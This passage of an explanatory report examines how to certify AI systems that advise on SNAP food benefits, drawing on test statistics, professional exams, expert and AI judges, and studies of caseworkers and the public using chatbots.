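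*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against a simple formula that many evaluators use to estimate the uncertainty in a test score, because it fails on small tests. If a system answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though the system could still get other questions wrong.

Serious errors should be rare, so a good system may make none during the test. Suppose specialists check 300 independent cases and find no eligible family that the system told not to apply. If the true rate of such errors were r, the chance of 300 clean cases would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out a rate just below 1%. The upper limit on r after a clean test is about 3 divided by the number of cases. To lower it to one in 1,000, the certifier would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

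The cases have to be independent. A tester could get 300 answers by asking 30 questions ten times each, but a system that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. If it always gave the same answer, the tester would have only 30 cases, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%. Real systems vary somewhat, so the limit would fall between those figures. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, allowing for related trials widened the ranges for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. For the same reason, the 2,931 marking criteria in Public Benefits Bench are not 2,931 independent cases.

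Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. In NIST's analysis, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. For the table task, new questions would therefore be more useful than extra runs.

#### Errors in one group of households

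A system can have a high average score and still serve one group badly. Suppose 20 of the 200 test households have a self-employed member, whose income the system has to work out from business receipts and costs.

| Households | Correct | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a self-employed member | 180 of 180 | 100% | 97.9% to 100% |
| With a self-employed member | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
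| All | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |

The system's overall score is excellent, but it does no better than chance on self-employed families. With only 20 such cases, the certifier can't tell whether its true accuracy for them is closer to 30% or 70%. A random sample contains few households of any rare type, so the tester has to add more of them, then weight the results to get a fair overall average.

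Certification therefore takes many test cases. Showing that the serious error rate is below about 1% takes 300 cases without a serious error for each group, or 3,000 for ten groups that don't overlap. The certifier should also choose the groups before seeing the results. About one in 20 ranges calculated at 95% confidence will miss the true value by chance, so someone who searches through enough groups will eventually find one that looks bad.

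### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. NIST (2026) says the programme is meant to reduce the risk that test data ends up in training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers and subject specialists can contribute private datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. The first three tasks concern image analysis, but a state agency could in principle offer a set of SNAP cases.

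The German benchmark MÖVE gives some idea of how much private questions can change model rankings. Dalerci and colleagues ranked 39 models using all their datasets, then again using only the public ones. In question answering, 16 models moved by five or more places. The private questions may have tested something about German administration that the public ones did not. But some of the private sets were small, one with only 40 examples, so some of the movement may be noise. The researchers did not check whether any model had been trained on the public data.

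If a developer can submit many versions of a system and see each score, it can tune the system to a secret test without reading the questions. It simply keeps the changes that raise the score. A certifier therefore has to limit the number of attempts or change the questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps.

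The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check the answers. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro by examining tasks in its public portion. If a private SNAP test had the same share of broken questions, a developer whose system failed could not show that the answer key was wrong, and applicants could not find out that the key still used Alaska's old asset limit.

A certifier can reduce this drawback by letting independent SNAP specialists inspect the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing sample questions and the results for each group of households. It can also publish the full test once it stops using it, and many SNAP questions need new answers every October anyway.

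## Can human exams and human experts vouch for an AI system?

People who decide cases for a government usually need a credential, a recognised statement that they have met a professional standard. An agency could give an AI system the exam for that credential, or ask people who already hold it to judge the system's work. Both methods rely on a credentialing process designed for people, and the exam is only one part of that process.

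### What a human credential rests on

Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, sets unusually extensive requirements for candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the chamber's 2025 recruitment for 13 places. Candidates needed a law degree, a pass in a professional exam such as the one for judges or attorneys, five years of experience in procurement and civil law, and a clean criminal record. They then took a 50-question knowledge test, had two hours to write a judgment on a sample case, and were interviewed about their character and professional skills.

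Most credentials also have a defined scope, many require their holders to keep studying, and a professional body can usually withdraw them for misconduct. The table lists these supports and the closest equivalent an AI system could have for each.

| Support | What it adds for a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited education | Years of study at a school that outsiders have inspected | Training data, which outsiders can seldom check |
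| Exam | Evidence of knowledge and some skills | The same exam, or a benchmark |
| Supervised practice | Evidence from real cases, with someone there to catch errors | A trial in which caseworkers review every answer |
| Defined scope | A limit on the work the holder may do | Restrictions on topics and tools, if they hold reliably |
| Continuing assessment | Evidence that knowledge is current | New tests when the rules or the system change |
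| Discipline | A reason to take care, and a way to remove the careless | Withdrawal of the system, or penalties for its developer |

An AI system can take the exam immediately, but someone has to build the other supports, such as discipline and supervised practice. Discipline transfers least well, because a caseworker who could lose her job has a reason to look up a doubtful rule, while a penalty for an AI system's mistakes can only influence the company or agency behind it. Supervised practice may be easier to arrange for an AI system than for a person. Copies of the same version are identical, so a trial in one office is evidence about the copies in other offices, provided they have the same documents and settings. Some proposals would license medical AI in stages, much as regulators license clinicians, partly to supply these missing supports.

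*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes the same point about medical board exams. Doctors take them at the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies a level of training that the exam did not test. The same score from a model does not imply that training.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions that could come up at work. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is often enough to test a person's understanding. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless ways that are possible in theory, and they do so consistently. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

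Their formal version treats an understanding of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f\*, and F is the set of functions that people actually hold. A set of exam questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*.

In other words, nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings can answer all the questions in S correctly.

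Suppose trainee caseworkers make only two mistakes about SNAP households. Some think everyone on a lease belongs to one household, and others think only relatives do. Two cases would expose both errors: unrelated housemates who buy and cook their food separately, and unrelated friends who live together and share all their meals. A trainee who gets both right must be using the correct rule. But a model might get both right and still go wrong when the housemates are former partners, or when the applicant mentions the fridge before the lease. If models can misunderstand the rule in ways that people do not, these two cases are not enough to show that a model understands it.

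Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% each of the tasks that involved producing an example and those that involved editing one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

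These models are old, and current ones probably do better. The study also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel, so some of the models' failures may be on tasks that people also find hard. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that success on one task predicts success on another less well in models than in people. The results are consistent with that claim, but the study did not measure the difference.

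Mancoridis and colleagues accept that an exam score still predicts how a model will do on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. But a credential is also supposed to show that its holder can do work the exam didn't test.

### Four privacy and AI governance exams

The most direct test of human credentials in a field of government is in privacy regulation. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models the sample exams for four certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade association. Three of the certificates are accredited under ISO 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The models had no reference materials, and their instructions described them as certified privacy professionals taking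 a high-stakes exam. Each exam had 90 multiple-choice questions, except the AI governance exam, which had 99 after the researchers removed a question that asked for an ordered list.

| Exam | Best score | GPT-5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy law (CIPP/US) | 93.4% (GPT-5) | 93.4% | 63.3% |
| Managing a privacy programme (CIPM) | 92.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.0% | 57.8% |
| Privacy technology (CIPT) | 92.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) | 90.0% | 66.7% |
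| AI governance (AIGP) | 93.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91.9% | 72.7% |

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored lowest on all four exams. The strongest models would probably have passed them all, but nobody outside the IAPP can be sure, because the association uses a secret formula to convert answers to a score out of 500, with 300 needed to pass. Witherspoon and colleagues first say that 85% correct is generally enough, whichever questions a candidate gets right, and later put the pass mark at about 66% to 83%. Llama-3-8B's 66.7% on privacy technology could therefore be a pass or a fail.

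The paper also contains numerical errors. According to its conclusion, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored more than 90% on all four exams, but none did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% on US privacy law, and each of the other two scored exactly 90% at least once. More seriously, some totals do not match the scores by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total on the technology exam is 83 correct answers out of 90, but its topic scores add up to 68, or 76%. A score of 76% would fall in the range where a pass is uncertain.

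The researchers also report a correlation of only 0.24 between scores on the management and technology exams, and conclude that managing a privacy programme is a distinct skill. However, the correlation calculated from their published scores is 0.87, largely because Llama-3-8B did badly on both exams. The conclusion may be true of people, but this study does not support it for models.

The study's design limits its results because the sample exams are not the official ones, anyone can buy them, and the researchers did not check whether the models had seen the questions in training. The overall score also doesn't show that the questions about state privacy laws were among the hardest, with no model getting more than 11 of the 14 right. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a field like SNAP, where so much depends on the state.

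### The bar exam dispute

An earlier result shows how much the meaning of an exam score depends on the group it is compared with. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The report placed this score around the 90th percentile of test-takers and recorded no contamination.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no source in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4's percentile. The percentile roughly matched a table of February results from Illinois, where most February candidates have already failed in July and tend to score much lower. Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank against other groups.

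| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 48th percentile |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th (the paper gives both) | 15th |

The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. However, passing doesn't depend on the percentile, because a licence requires a minimum score, and 298 would be enough in any state that uses the exam.

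The essays are a bigger problem because they make up half of that score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned the essay marks. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises the objections: the graders did not use the standard marking guides of real bar exams, and outsiders cannot verify the claim that GPT-4 had not seen the questions.

The Polish study avoided the marking problem by having the official committee grade the models' work. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written judgment. Karp and colleagues found invented material, wrongly cited provisions and weak arguments. They also cite an earlier study of Brazil's bar exam, in which models passed the multiple-choice stage but did poorly on the written one. All these models are now well behind the best, so a current system might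 pass. The results still show that a model can do satisfactorily on the knowledge part of an exam and poorly on the written part, which the privacy exams did not have.

### Are human exams valid for machines?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

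Their technical argument is about measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. In a simple model, a candidate's result on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the ability that the exam is meant to measure, αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and εᵢ is random error. Test makers estimate these values from human candidates. Invariance requires that a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chances of each result on each question. If λᵢ differs between them, the same total score can mean different things.

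A question about Nebraska's definition of liquid assets might be a good test of general competence for a caseworker but a poor one for a model. A caseworker who knows the definition by heart has probably handled many Nebraska cases, and so has probably learned to read a bank statement and to notice when an applicant has misunderstood a question. A model may know the definition because it appeared often in its training data, without having learned those other skills.

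Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", in which an AI system's good result on the bar exam encourages people to trust it with legal work. They mention three lawyers sanctioned in Wyoming for citing cases that an AI had made up. The incident shows misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that exam results caused it.

Their argument is most convincing for personality and intelligence tests, where the score has little meaning apart from the hidden trait. An exam on privacy law, however, is partly a direct sample of the knowledge the job requires. If a model correctly states when a company must report a data breach, the statement is correct whatever produced it. The validity problem arises when a certifier infers something the exam did not test, such as whether the model would notice that a breach had happened.

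The main reply is that human exams give a familiar minimum standard. A profession has already decided what a beginner must know, and officials understand roughly what a pass involves. Witherspoon and colleagues make a moderate version of this claim, that passing indicates competence in the foundations of privacy practice, although the exams do not cover all the work and judgement the job requires. On this view, a fail is more informative than a pass. A system that scores 57.8% on privacy management lacks knowledge that the profession expects of newcomers, so an agency can reject it for that job with little or no further testing. A score of 92% would justify testing the system further.

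Multiple-choice exams need extra care even when used only as a minimum requirement. Sharma and colleagues found that reordering the answer options changed how models ranked on a popular test, and they cite a study in which models could often pick the right answer without seeing the question. A certifier can shuffle the options on every run, and can also give the system the options alone to see how far it scores above chance.

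The certifier could also check directly whether the exam predicts how well AI systems handle real cases. It would have many systems take the exam and then work through real case files, with the answers hidden from their developers. If the systems that pass do much better on the files than those that fail, the exam is useful for machines too. Finding enough different systems would be difficult. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals, so 100 of them could amount to only a handful of independent cases.

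### Experts as judges

The other way to use human credentials is to have people who hold them mark the system's work. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, describes in detail how such people were recruited and screened. More than 1,000 took part, all with at least three years of practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Each passed an exam in their field and then completed a trial task, which a senior specialist reviewed. Candidates whose work was weak or inconsistent were dropped.

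The experts wrote 1,346 tasks from their own work, up to three each, with a reference answer for every task. They then prepared rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. Most have 15 to 40 items, each of which is either true or false of an answer and carries a weight from 1 to 10. A language model drafted the rubric, an expert rewrote it, and a second expert reviewed every line. The score is

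S = Σ wᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i and xᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not.

Weights let experts mark some omissions as worse than others, but when the scores are added up, good points can still make up for an error that should disqualify the answer. Suppose a rubric for the $10,000 question has five items with weights of 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3, and the heaviest item requires that the answer not discourage an eligible family from applying. An answer that fails only this item scores 20 out of 30, or 67%, which is higher than the best model's average on XpertBench (66.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6). For certification, some items should be conditions that an answer has to meet whatever else it contains.

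XpertBench's screening is a reasonable model for a SNAP panel, except that the field exam and the trial task would have to be about SNAP. A law licence shows that someone can read a regulation, but not that she has ever handled a food benefits case.

#### Measuring agreement

If two qualified people mark the same answer differently, the mark depends on who gave it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which both graders give the same mark, but this can look high by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

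κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If those two graders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. The 80.6% agreement between Claude and the SNAP specialists on Public Benefits Bench gives a kappa of roughly 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works with more than two graders or categories. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

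#### When experts disagree

The remedy for low agreement among graders depends on its cause. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from Forum AI, an organisation that builds expert-based evaluations. If graders keep disagreeing about one standard, its wording is probably unclear, and the team rewrites it. When the standard is clear but reasonable experts still differ, the team puts the case to a larger group and takes a majority vote if that group cannot agree.

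A vote produces a usable answer key, but it can hide the most important fact about a case, which is that experts disagree on it. For Maria, who still lives with her ex, Jordan, a panel of five agency officials and two legal aid lawyers might vote one way, and a panel of two officials and five lawyers might vote the other. Neither vote would show that the question has a single right answer. XpertBench avoids the problem by leaving out tasks whose marking depends on subjective preference, so its scores are little evidence of how systems handle such cases. A better rubric for Maria's case would accept either conclusion if the reasoning was sound, and would require the answer to mention that the agency might see it differently. Goldfarb and colleagues plan a similar approach, using labels that preserve the ambiguity instead of resolving it.

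### AI judges trained on expert standards

Experts are too expensive to mark thousands of answers after every update, so most large evaluations use a model as the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to make such a judge follow expert standards. Senior specialists explained how they assessed AI answers about current affairs, and the team turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used these standards to label a set of answers. The team then adjusted the AI judge until its labels matched the experts' as closely as possible, and tested it on answers that had not been used for the adjustment.

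The table gives the results on those new answers. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), averaged here over the categories. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the experts confirmed, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the judge found.

| What the graders decided | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
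|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a cited source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The team wanted an alpha of at least 0.67, and the experts fell just short of that on political lean. The columns are not directly comparable, because alpha corrects for chance and F1 does not, so the judge's F1 of 0.97 doesn't show that the judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

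Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their expert-guided judge with two AI coding agents that had to write their own standards from a short description and some examples. The judge reached a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, against 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. They conclude that a capable model cannot replace expert guidance, but the comparison favours their judge. A source counted as bad if it fell into certain of the experts' own categories, such as commercial content, and the agents had never seen those categories. Part of the gap must come from knowing the definitions, which any evaluator could write into the instructions.

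The judge did less well at ranking whole answers by overall source quality. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, though the agents' correlations were lower still, at 0.14 and 0.16. XpertBench's judge, which sees one answer marked by experts before it marks another, did moderately well. When it compared answers, it agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it contradicted them, which means it agreed about 76% of the time if there were no ties.

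In the Polish study, AI judges often differed from the examining committee on the written judgments. This is compatible with the better results on news sources, because deciding whether a website is a newspaper or a shop is a small, clearly defined question, while grading a legal judgment requires following an argument for several pages and noticing what is missing. Karp and colleagues add that legal answers must always be correct, so a judge that is right on average is not enough. A SNAP certifier could probably let an AI judge check whether an answer cites the current state manual. For denials and disputed households, it should also have people grade a random sample and publish how often they overrule the AI judge. Forum AI's standards can't simply be reused for SNAP either, since Goldfarb and colleagues state that each new field needs its own experts and standards.

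### Choosing an expert without being one

An official who wants to rely on this evidence usually cannot judge the system's answers herself, so she has to decide whether to trust the system, its developer or the panel that marked it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson could use, some of which apply to AI better than others.

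The first is the experts' arguments. A layperson who cannot check the premises can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman cautions that a quick, smooth reply may be only polish. This indicator is nearly worthless for language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of those who testify about it, and regards the first as very unpromising for a layperson. But assessing the issue oneself is more promising for simple benefit rules, and a system's arguments can help. If it quotes the page of the Idaho manual that gives the asset limit, the official can open the page and read it.

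Another kind is agreement from other experts. Goldman shows with probabilities why numbers alone can mislead. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' statements that H is true. Together the statements multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)].

Suppose the first ratio is 9. If the second expert is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the second ratio is also 9, and the odds rise 81-fold. But a disciple repeats whatever the first expert says whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds rise only 9-fold. Three chatbots that all give Alaska's old asset limit may have learned it from the same outdated pages, so an official should treat their agreement as little more than one opinion.

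Goldman's third source is the judgement of "meta-experts", people qualified to assess other experts. He includes credentials in this category because an established authority grants them to people who have mastered what it considers fundamental. A certificate for an AI system would be evidence of the same kind, but the layperson would then have to assess the certifier's methods and independence instead of the system's expertise.

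Her fourth source, the experts' interests, is often the easiest to investigate. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system's developer profits from favourable test results, although the system itself earns no fee for a favourable answer. The developer's own results therefore deserve less weight than an outsider's, even if nobody has lied.

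The last source, the expert's track record, may be the best, and it applies well to AI systems. Goldman argues that a layperson can check past answers in a field she does not understand, because many claims become easy to check later. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Benefit decisions are similar. If a system predicts that a household will qualify for $688 a month, the household can apply and, some weeks later, compare the prediction with the amount in the agency's notice.

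The SNAP record can omit cases in which the system wrongly discouraged a family, because the family may never apply and nobody then discovers the mistake. A certifier could look for these mistakes by having specialists work through a random sample of the cases in which the system advised against applying. The agency's notice can also be wrong, as it was for the mother in Alaska.

### Judging a system that outperforms its examiners

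Expert marking becomes less reliable as the system approaches the experts' level. If the experts' answer key contains mistakes, a system that shares those mistakes can outscore one that makes none. In one small example, GPT-5 and the specialist marking its answer both missed Alaska's rule change. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different targets.

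A certifier can reduce the problem by treating each disagreement between the system and the answer key as an open question. New experts would see both answers with their reasons and sources, without knowing which came from the system, and would correct the key where it was wrong. They should also review a sample of the matching answers.

Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. XpertBench used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, although that model scored 38.2% on the tasks, the lowest of the 14 models in the results. With a rubric and a marked example, it still ranked stronger models' answers moderately well. Similarly, a caseworker who could not have found an obscure exemption may be able to confirm it once the system cites the paragraph. A simple program can recalculate a benefit from the figures in the file.

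Neither method settles what a vague rule means. The agency, then a hearing officer and perhaps a court, would decide whether Maria and Jordan "customarily" prepare meals together. A system might argue the point better than every specialist on the panel, but its answer would become correct only if those authorities accepted it.

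## Does test performance carry over to use by officials and the public?

Most AI systems in government only give advice. A caseworker or an applicant reads the answer and decides what to do, so the system's knowledge helps a household only if that person understands it and acts on it correctly. Someone assessing an advisory tool therefore has to separate three quantities:

- the system's accuracy when it answers alone
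- the person's accuracy without the system
- the person's accuracy when using the system

Benchmarks measure how well an AI system performs alone, and professional exams measure how well a person performs alone. Certifying an advisory tool requires testing how well people perform with it and comparing that with how well they perform without it, to show whether the tool helps.

### An experiment with caseworkers

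In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects the accuracy of the caseworkers who read them. They developed 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The topics came from USDA's quality control data, which record errors reviewers find in state agencies' SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, quality control auditors revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer.

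Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 of the questions. The caseworkers, who had four years of experience on average, help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes but do not decide cases. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one.

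The researchers simulated the chatbot by having OpenAI models generate suggestions in advance. For each question, they picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, where they could, the most plausible wrong one. They then set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels between 53% and 100% by swapping correct suggestions for wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
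|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers, but those with a nearly perfect one still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, although they could have scored almost 100% by copying its answers. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was wide once it was above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group.

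The name suggests that people trust a chatbot less as it improves, but a simpler explanation fits the averages about as well. If caseworkers accept a fixed share f of suggestions, whatever their quality, and otherwise answer as they would have done alone, then

accuracy with the chatbot = f × chatbot's accuracy + (1 − f) × 49%.

With f at 60% and the chatbot in the middle of each range, this gives 57%, 72% and 78%, close to the 57%, 73% and 76% in the table. How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot also did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. The exact point where the gains level off is uncertain because only 17 people saw a chatbot in the middle range.

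#### What a wrong suggestion costs

The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, which were harder than average. On these, the control group scored 38%, caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion scored 73%, and those who saw a wrong one scored about 19%. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group could answer unaided.

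These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it does more good than harm:

break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (gain from a correct one + loss from a wrong one)

Across all 35 questions, the break-even accuracy for the chatbot's suggestions is 19 ÷ (35 + 19), or about 35%. For easy questions, where a correct suggestion added only about 10 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 50, it is about 83%. The second estimate rests on only four questions, so it could easily be far off. Still, it suggests an agency should not judge a chatbot by its average score alone, because a tool that helps greatly with unusual deductions could make experienced staff worse at the questions they handle every day.

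The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbots were. The correlation between actual and perceived accuracy was only 0.04. An agency will therefore learn little about a tool's reliability by asking staff whether it seems reliable.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers the exact passages from the policy manual so that they can check an answer themselves, but had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. They are more doubtful about general warnings, which have worked poorly in other studies and could make people distrust correct answers too. They suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all for questions that decide whether a client is eligible.

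The experiment probably overstates the benefit of a chatbot in normal work. Caseworkers did not have to describe the case or write a question, and the researchers had selected the best correct suggestions. A caseworker who can consult a manual or a colleague would also probably score above 49% without a chatbot. About 37% of participants failed a check for careful reading, but excluding them gave similar results.

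The chatbot's own accuracy also depended on the form of the question. The caseworkers' organisations had been piloting a real assistant built by Nava, a company that works on public services. It got 85% of the questions right when they were multiple-choice, but 76% when it answered in its own words, as it would for a real client.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

Someone without training has to do more than accept or reject a suggestion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the whole exchange between user and chatbot. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with symptoms and asked them to name the medical conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three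 chatbot models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

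The transcripts show two points where communication failed. First, people often left out details from the scenario, so the model had incomplete information. The models' replies in these conversations included a relevant condition only about two-thirds of the time, well below the 94.9% they reached when tested alone. Second, many users left the right suggestion out of their final answer, partly because the models often gave several possibilities, some of them wrong. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in much the same way, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

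A SNAP applicant could lose information at the same two points. She may not mention that her $10,000 is in a pension, because she does not know it matters. If the system then explains both the general asset limit and the exemption for pensions, she may remember only the limit.

The Oxford team also tried replacing the human participants with models that played patients. Results with these simulated patients did not predict the failures seen with human participants. This is a problem for Public Benefits Bench, where a model plays the SNAP client. The model may describe the client's circumstances more clearly than a worried applicant would, and nobody has to act on the answer.

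The tested models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing information, so the gap could well be smaller now. But greater accuracy alone would not close it, since the gap in the caseworker experiment was still over 20 percentage points when the suggestions were almost always right. The two studies differ on whether the tool helped at all, probably because the caseworkers received suggestions from a chatbot that already had the full details of the case.

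### Newer models on simulated and past cases

The 2026 studies of stronger models mostly test the system alone. Microsoft published one in *Science* on October 22, 2026, on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions the patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. The results given here come from the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On records from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

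This is strong performance on a more realistic task than an exam, because the system had to decide what to ask and which tests were worth the money. According to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's panel of agents added to it. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The comparison favours the system in one respect, because hospitals usually send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. The cases were also simulations. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Unlike a simulated patient, a real one may forget a symptom or refuse a test. The published results also do not show how doctors would perform with the system's help.

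| Study | System alone | Person alone | Person using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues, best chatbots | 96% to 100%, set by the researchers | 49% | 76% |
| Bean, Payne and colleagues, naming a condition | 94.9% | At least as good as with a chatbot, using other sources | Under 34.5% |
| Microsoft, difficult cases | 83% | 22%, or 36% with references | Not reported |

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to practice by testing an OpenAI reasoning model on records of actual emergency cases, which contain the gaps and irrelevant details that a written test leaves out. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But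 the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not show whether doctors would have followed the model's advice or whether the patients would have been better off. Microsoft is working with the same hospital on a study of real patients, which could begin to answer both questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that even when a consumer health system is tested alone, the format of the test partly determines how often it appears to misjudge the urgency of a case. Some apparent failures could therefore disappear in ordinary conversation. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't weaken the Oxford finding about people.

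### Government systems in use

#### New York City's business chatbot

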